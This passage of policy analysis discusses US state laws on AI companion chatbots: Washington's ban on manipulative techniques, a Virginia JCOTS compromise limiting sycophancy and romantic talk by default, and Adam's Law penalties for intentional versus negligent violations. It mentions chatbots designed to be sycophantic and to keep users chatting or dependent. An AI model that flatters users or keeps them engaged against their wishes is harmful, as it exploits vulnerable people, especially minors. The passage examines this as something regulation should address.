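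Most of these restrictions protect only minors. The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* asked Washington to extend its ban on manipulative techniques to everyone, since many adults are vulnerable too. The objection is that adults may want what these laws forbid. A widower might like his chatbot to say it missed him, and may not want the state to decide that this is bad for him. He may also have a constitutional argument in the United States, because the First Amendment protects the right to listen as well as to speak. JCOTS thought it too early to say whether anyone would challenge the state laws on this ground.

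JCOTS suggests a compromise for Virginia in which chatbots would start with limited sycophancy and no romantic conversation, and adults could turn these features on through an account. For all users, the law would forbid designs that make leaving a chat or deleting an account harder than staying. A widower could still have an affectionate companion, but it couldn't be designed to keep him chatting when he wants to go to bed. For adults, this seems better than a ban, although it wouldn't help someone who turns everything on and then can't stop.

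Intent can also affect the penalty without affecting whether a company broke the law. Adam's Law allows up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A company that left the time limits off for 10,000 children could owe up to $50 million if it was negligent, or $150 million if it did so intentionally. Prosecutors would need internal documents only to win the extra $100 million. Even then, they would have to prove that the company meant to leave the limits off, but not that it wanted the children to become dependent.
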